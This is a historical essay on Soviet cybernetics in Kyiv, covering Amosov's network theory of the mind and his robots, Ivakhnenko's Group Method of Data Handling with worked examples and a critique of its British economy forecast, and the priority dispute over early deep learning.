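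The department's history describes his Soviet colleagues' reaction to the 1965 book as "weakly aggressive". Official doctrine had long required physiologists to follow Ivan Pavlov's theory of reflexes, and according to the history, the authorities would have rejected the book outright five or ten years earlier. By 1965 the traditional physiologists had lost much of a public debate in the journal *Voprosy Filosofii* ("Questions of Philosophy"), and psychologists were starting to describe thought as information processing. Amosov was also a deputy of the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, which helped make his theory ideologically acceptable. The department's work continued without interference. The history doesn't record the critics' arguments, so it is hard to tell whether any of them raised the problem of hand-set numbers.

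### Will, feelings and control

Amosov expected the first artificial intellect to be fairly limited. It would be a heuristic model of how the brain handles meaning, but not emotion, and could do much of the work of processing scientific literature. It would not yet be a "model of personality" with creativity and will.

The word "yet" suggests that he considered an artificial will possible. His theory has no obvious barrier to one, since feelings are part of the same network as concepts and actions, and he believed a program could survive a change of material. But he did not ask in the booklet whether such a machine would feel anything.

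Amosov considered machines that might outgrow human direction. His classification of complex systems runs from the cell through the organism with a cortex to human society, and then to a hypothetical system of machines. This system would have unlimited powers of self-organisation and would spread without limit, though he added that it might never come about.

When discussing the use of models to govern, Amosov cited Glushkov's proposal to manage the Soviet economy with a model that officials would keep correcting as reports came in. He liked the idea, but he thought nobody could plan an economy many years ahead, because inventions and changing tastes would alter the system itself.

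Amosov hoped that machines would at least avoid the human tendency to get carried away by one idea until it distorts everything else. Then he doubted even this, because a complex model has to learn, and learning changes its original programs. He answered that people could regulate the learning, but he did not explain how, which is the hard part of the problem.

### From theory to robots

Amosov strongly objected when members of his department wanted to build robots, because he saw hardware as a digression. They persuaded him. Ernst Kussul started and supervised this work, and later succeeded Amosov as head of the department.

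Other members of the group kept working on the larger theory. In *Intelligent Behaviour Systems Based on Semantic Networks* (1973), Amosov, Kasatkin and colleagues proposed networks for planning, making decisions, forming complex concepts and judging situations. Kussul was a co-author, so the robot builders were still involved in the work on the mind.

Amosov's own booklet contained a good argument for building the model as an electronic network. A digital computer of the time had to calculate the nodes one after another, and he feared that a model with several thousand elements would take so long that the results would lose their value. In an electronic network, all the nodes act at once. But he also pointed out that suitable circuits were hard to build, and that circuits whose links grew stronger with practice were even harder.

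Between 1972 and 1975 the department built its first robot, TAIR (Transport Automatic Integral Robot), a motorised three-wheeled cart with a rangefinder and touch sensors. The nodes of its network were special transistor circuits, and the links were resistors. The choice of resistor set the strength of a link, so changing that strength meant replacing the resistor.

The group tested TAIR in the park beside Amosov's heart clinic, where the department then had its rooms. An operator gave it the coordinates of a destination, and it had to get there without hitting people, trees or benches. Shakey, the best-known American robot of the period, had a harder task and used logic to plan its moves, but it worked in specially prepared rooms.

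In 1975 the department presented the robot at the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Tbilisi and showed a short film of it. *Transport Robot with Network Control System* (Amosov, Kussul and Fomenko, 1975) described the network's inputs and general structure and set out a programme for improving it. Another paper at the conference, *Active Semantic Networks in Robots with Independent Control* (Amosov, Kasatkin and Kasatkina, 1975), dealt with networks of concepts for robots.

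According to the department's history, TAIR was the first autonomous transport robot in the Soviet Union. It moved purposefully and avoided obstacles, which Glushkov's robot hand never did. The history gives no distances or collision counts, so the robot's reliability is unknown. TAIR showed that a network of circuits could steer a vehicle outdoors, but it was a poor test of Amosov's theory of the mind, because a vehicle can avoid obstacles without a sense of duty or any idea of what other people would feel.

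The tests also convinced the group that it would need trainable networks. The designers had fixed TAIR's links in advance and could not foresee every arrangement of trees and passers-by. Amosov's theory had always included links that strengthen with use, but the hardware lacked them.

In 1979 the group built MALYSH ("little one") to study network-controlled robots that could learn. STAR followed in 1980–81 as a prototype for testing the control of a larger transport robot based on a commercial truck loader. In *Description of a moving robot as a neuron-like network*, Gol'tsev and Kussul' (1982) reported experiments with a laboratory mock-up. Its navigation system continuously updated the robot's position, and a network steered it round obstacles to a destination set by the operator.

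The last of these robots, MAVR, dates from 1984–86. The Soviet defence ministry ordered the research because it wanted an autonomous vehicle for rough ground. MAVR had barrel-shaped wheels that protected the control circuits inside them, and it used rangefinders and optical and touch sensors. By then the party and government were promoting robotics, which helped the department find support. But Soviet industry could not make effective use of such complicated machines, and the enthusiasm faded. The department moved on to other uses of networks, including VESTA, a program that helped experts turn their vague knowledge into a network that could support decisions.

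## Ivakhnenko's view: let the data choose the model

Alexey Ivakhnenko wanted a computer to generate many candidate formulas and keep the ones that best predicted data it had not used to fit them. He did not want to work out in advance how the data arose, as Kovalevsky did, or to set a network's links by hand, as Amosov did.

Ivakhnenko came to this view from control engineering. He was born in 1913 and, according to a biography from Kyiv Polytechnic Institute, worked until 1944 in a Moscow laboratory led by Sergei Lebedev. By 1956 he headed a laboratory at the Ukrainian academy's Institute of Electrical Engineering. He specialised in combined control. A combined heating controller uses feedback, like a thermostat, but also measures the outside temperature and starts heating before the room cools.

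Ivakhnenko moved to the Institute of Cybernetics with his whole team in 1963, at Glushkov's invitation, according to *Formation and Development of Self-Organizing Intelligent Technologies of Inductive Modeling* (Stepashko, 2018). Volodymyr Stepashko is a former student of Ivakhnenko's who later headed the department that continues his work. The Kyiv Polytechnic biography says Ivakhnenko became head of the institute's department of combined control systems in 1964. Both dates may be right, if the formal appointment came after the move. He ran the department until 1989.

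Glushkov's memoir does not mention Ivakhnenko, but this is weak evidence of what Glushkov thought of him. Glushkov named two other established scientists he had invited, B. B. Timofeev and G. E. Pukhov, only as examples, and one recording breaks off during his discussion of the control engineers of the time, where he might have mentioned Ivakhnenko. However, Glushkov also described his AI programme at some length without including Ivakhnenko's method, so he probably did not think of the method as part of his own plan.

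### Alpha

Ivakhnenko's first learning machine was a recognition system called Alpha. Stepashko says it was the first in the world to demonstrate self-learning, but gives no details of the demonstration. He also places Alpha at the Institute of Cybernetics, which is probably wrong, because Ivakhnenko discussed it in an article he submitted in June 1962, before he moved there. An English version of the article appeared in *Foreign Developments in Machine Translation and Information Processing*, a US government series published by the Joint Publications Research Service.

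Alpha had a group of "associated cells" for each letter or figure. When a letter reached the input, the matching group produced a voltage close to its maximum. Small differences in how the letter was drawn changed the voltage only a little, so the machine gave all the versions the same name. When the capital and small forms of a letter differed too much for this, they needed separate groups, and a logical "or" could then join the two outputs.

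The article was about how many layers of cells such a machine should have. A machine for reading phrases could recognise letters in one layer, syllables in the next, then words, then phrases, or it could recognise whole phrases directly. Ivakhnenko compared the designs on a vocabulary of 16 words and 20 phrases, and argued that a single layer was the most economical because it needed the fewest cells. The result probably depends on the small number of phrases, since a one-layer machine needs a new group for every phrase, while a multi-layer machine can reuse its letters and words. Six years later he published a method that relied on many layers.

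### Breeding formulas

Control engineers usually described a system with differential equations derived from knowledge of how its parts worked. Ivakhnenko started instead from "I know that I know nothing". In *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems* (1971), he argued that deriving such equations was impossible for a really complex system, because nobody could trace all the paths from its inputs to its outputs.

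He compared his alternative to plant breeding. A breeder sows many seeds, picks the best plants from the harvest, crosses them and sows again, without needing a theory of what makes a good plant. One generation is not enough for a difficult trait, but the plants degenerate after too many.

Ivakhnenko published the method in 1968 in the Kyiv journal *Avtomatyka*. Its English name, Group Method of Data Handling (GMDH), comes from the journal's American translators. The standard version works like this:

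1. Divide the data into two sets, A and B.
2. For each pair of inputs u and v, fit the formula y = a + bu + cv + du² + ev² + fuv to set A, choosing the six coefficients that give the smallest sum of squared errors.
3. Measure each formula's error on set B and keep the best few.
4. Treat the outputs of the surviving formulas as the inputs to a new layer, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the lowest error on B no longer falls, and use the best formula found so far.

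Ivakhnenko's school calls the error on B an external criterion, because it uses data that played no part in fitting the coefficients. The error on A can't be used to choose between formulas of different complexity, since adding a term to a formula never makes its best fit to A worse. Suppose A contains the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 3), and B contains (3, 4). A quadratic can pass through all three points in A exactly, so it fits A better than any straight line. But at x = 3 it predicts 6, while the best straight line for A predicts about 4.3, which is much closer to the value of 4 in B.

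Stepashko describes another external criterion, which measures how much a formula fitted to A differs from one of the same type fitted to B. In the early 1980s Ivakhnenko's group developed a theory of how noise affects the choice of model. Its main result was that the noisier the data, the simpler the best model.

The method still depends on human choices. Someone has to choose the variables, the type of formula and the criterion, and Ivakhnenko left the choice of variables to experts. Kovalevsky's objection that no machine can learn an arbitrary classification therefore applies to GMDH too. GMDH relies on the assumption that good complicated formulas can be built from good simple ones.

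### What the layers save and what they miss

That assumption greatly reduces the computation. A full polynomial of degree 8 in 10 inputs has 43,758 coefficients, and least squares needs at least that many data points to determine them all. In GMDH each layer doubles the highest possible degree, so three layers reach degree 8. The final unit takes its inputs from two units in the second layer, which take theirs from at most four in the first. That makes at most seven units with six coefficients each, or 42 in total, and the program solves for only six at a time. But 42 coefficients can express only a tiny fraction of all polynomials of degree 8.

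Two invented targets show when this works. Suppose there are four independent inputs, each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and plenty of data. The first target is

y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

A formula using only x₁ and x₂ can match the first product exactly but cannot predict the second, which averages zero. Its best fit is therefore x₁x₂, which halves the mean squared error from 8/9 to 4/9. The pair x₃ and x₄ does equally well. The other four pairs, such as x₁ and x₃, do not reduce the error. The first layer therefore keeps u = x₁x₂ and v = x₃x₄, and the second combines them into y = u + v, which has no error.

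The second target is

y = x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Now no pair helps. Whatever x₁ and x₂ are, the product of the other two is as likely to be 1 as −1, so the best forecast is always zero. All six formulas have the same error, 16/81, apart from random variation in the sample. Keeping all six would not help, because the fitting has already set the coefficient of x₁x₂ to zero, leaving the second layer with nothing to multiply. Yet the right answer, u times v, is only two layers deep.

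A milder form of this problem occurs in practice when an input that looks useless in the first layer is dropped, even though it would have helped later. According to Stepashko, Ivakhnenko's school dealt with this in the 1970s by considering the original inputs again in every layer. This recovers an input that improves an existing formula, but it doesn't help with the second target, where there is no useful formula to improve.

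Another version, called COMBI, has no layers and tries every subset of a fixed list of terms. Four inputs give 16 possible products, counting the constant and the single inputs, and so 65,536 subsets. COMBI would find x₁x₂x₃x₄ easily. But the number of subsets doubles with each new term, and Stepashko puts the practical limit at about 30 terms.

### Forecasting the British economy

The 1971 paper introduced the method to American engineers. One of them, Roger Barron, had met Ivakhnenko in the Soviet Union in 1968 and invited him to write it. The paper's main example is a model of the British economy, based on seven variables for the 15 years from 1954 to 1968.

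Ivakhnenko wanted to predict an index he calculated from employment income and gross trading surplus. He first fitted a smooth trend to each variable and worked with the deviations from it. Allowing for earlier years' values left 13 usable data points. He put the ten with the largest variation in the training set and the other three in the testing set.

Ivakhnenko took the 14 current or earlier values of the variables that correlated most strongly with the index. They form 91 pairs, so the first layer had 91 formulas, each with six coefficients fitted to ten points. The 14 formulas with the lowest error on the three testing points went on to the next layer, which again had 91 pairs. The error reached its first minimum, 2.71 percent, in the sixth layer, where the model was a polynomial of degree 64. He said that control theory could not produce such an accurate description, and that linear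 equations gave errors of more than 100 percent.

He also made a forecast for 1969, which is a better test because that year had no part in the selection.

| | Index for 1969 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 0.6857 | 0.0053 |
| Trend with GMDH correction | 0.6978 | 0.0068 |
| True value | 0.691 | |

The model correctly predicted that the index would be above its trend, but the predicted deviation was more than twice the actual one, so the trend alone was a more accurate forecast.

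One forecast cannot settle whether a method works, but the 2.71 percent figure deserves little trust. Six layers of 91 formulas make 546 candidates, all judged on the same three points, so some were bound to do well by luck. Data used repeatedly to select the best formula are no longer an independent test of it. Ivakhnenko also noted that anyone repeating the forecast would need coefficients accurate to at least 15 decimal places, which suggests that tiny changes in them could throw off the model's results.

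He still expected the theory to revolutionise prediction. He proposed using it to compare the potential productivity of capitalism and socialism, so that people would not have to wait half a century to learn which was better.

### The first deep learning?

Deep learning means training networks with several layers so that the inner layers learn useful intermediate features. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) dates its first success to 1965, when Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa published the book *Cybernetic Predicting Devices*. Schmidhuber is a computer scientist whose own group helped develop the field, and he acknowledges that this looks like a conflict of interest.

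Schmidhuber bases his case on how the method works. In Ivakhnenko's networks every layer learns from data, the units can multiply their inputs, and a separate set of data determines the number of units and layers. Rosenblatt already had multilayer perceptrons in 1958, but only their last layer learned. Schmidhuber also cites the 1971 paper for a network with eight layers. The British model that Ivakhnenko selected had six, so the eight may include layers he computed past the minimum, though six would still be deep enough for the argument.

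The date of the multilayer algorithm is less certain than its description. Stepashko, who has reason to favor an early date, says that Ivakhnenko created it in 1968, and mentions the 1965 book only as part of his earlier work on recognition and forecasting. The book can in principle be checked in a 256-page English translation issued by the US government, *Cybernetic predicting devices, USSR* (1966). To support the 1965 date, it would have to describe layers built by fitting and selection, not just discuss prediction or perceptrons. Without such a passage, 1968 is the safer date.

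The three-year difference in dates matters because Schmidhuber's own chronology includes a proposal from 1967, when the Japanese researcher Shun-ichi Amari suggested training all the layers of a network together by stochastic gradient descent. This method repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Amari and his student Saito tried it on a five-layer network in which two layers could learn. If GMDH dates from 1968, Amari's proposal came first, though Ivakhnenko could still have been the first to train networks with many learning layers.

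Critics of the claim can also say that GMDH is a different kind of method. It fits one layer at a time and does not revise earlier layers, whereas today's networks adjust all their layers together using backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each weight affects the final error. Schmidhuber credits the Finnish researcher Seppo Linnainmaa with first publishing backpropagation, in 1970, and treats it as a separate development from Ivakhnenko's work.

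GMDH's inner units learn only features that are useful forecasts by themselves, so they can miss features needed for a target such as x₁x₂x₃x₄. Suppose one unit outputs p·x₁x₂, another outputs q·x₃x₄, and a third multiplies the two outputs and then scales the result by r. GMDH sets p to the value that makes p·x₁x₂ the best forecast of the target on its own. That value is zero, and no later step revises it. The output of the whole network, however, is pqr·x₁x₂x₃x₄. If p, q and r all start at ½, then pqr is ⅛, and raising any of them brings it closer to the correct value of 1. Gradient descent on all three can therefore find the solution.

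This is a real limitation, but it does not disqualify the method. In the example that adds two products, the first layer learns useful intermediate features. Training one layer at a time was also central to the work by Geoffrey Hinton and others that popularized the term "deep learning" after 2006, although they usually adjusted the whole network afterwards. The objection that the units are only regressions is weaker, because a modern unit is also a simple formula with fitted coefficients, and Ivakhnenko himself described his network as perceptron-like.

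The argument that today's systems do not descend from Ivakhnenko's work is stronger, but it concerns his influence, not whether he came first. Schmidhuber's earlier survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), lists the 1968 article under its full English title, which calls GMDH "a rival of the method of stochastic approximation". Stochastic approximation is the family of methods that includes stochastic gradient descent, so Ivakhnenko was offering an alternative to the approach that now trains almost all deep networks. There is little basis for calling him the ancestor of today's systems, though he has a good claim to early deep learning in the broad sense.

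Schmidhuber calls Ivakhnenko "the father of deep learning". In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he complained that Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had left Ivakhnenko out of their 2015 survey of deep learning in *Nature*. The dispute grew in 2024, when Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The prize honoured discoveries and inventions "that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks", according to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024). Schmidhuber called it a prize "for plagiarism" in a post quoted by Ciavarella in *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence?*, and said that the winners had republished methods by Ivakhnenko and Amari without citing them.

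In a longer version of the complaint, the online thread *IAIFI Research Panel* points out that neither the committee's document nor the 1985 paper on the Boltzmann machine, by David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, cites Ivakhnenko and Lapa.

Neither Hinton nor the committee seems to have answered the point about Ivakhnenko. Hinton did respond in 2020 to an earlier complaint from Schmidhuber about credit, saying that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. Marcus's *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* quotes Steve Hanson, a long-time defender of Hinton, as agreeing that the committee "didn't know" the history of neural networks "very well".

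Hinton and his colleagues overlooked Ivakhnenko's work, but the charge of plagiarism fits poorly because their Boltzmann machine learns in a different way. A Boltzmann machine is a network of on–off units that switch partly at random. It compares how often pairs of units are on together when it is shown data with how often they are on together when it runs freely, and uses the difference to adjust all its connections. Ivakhnenko's method fits polynomials, selects units on separate data and grows the network layer by layer. A history of learning in inner layers should still include his work.
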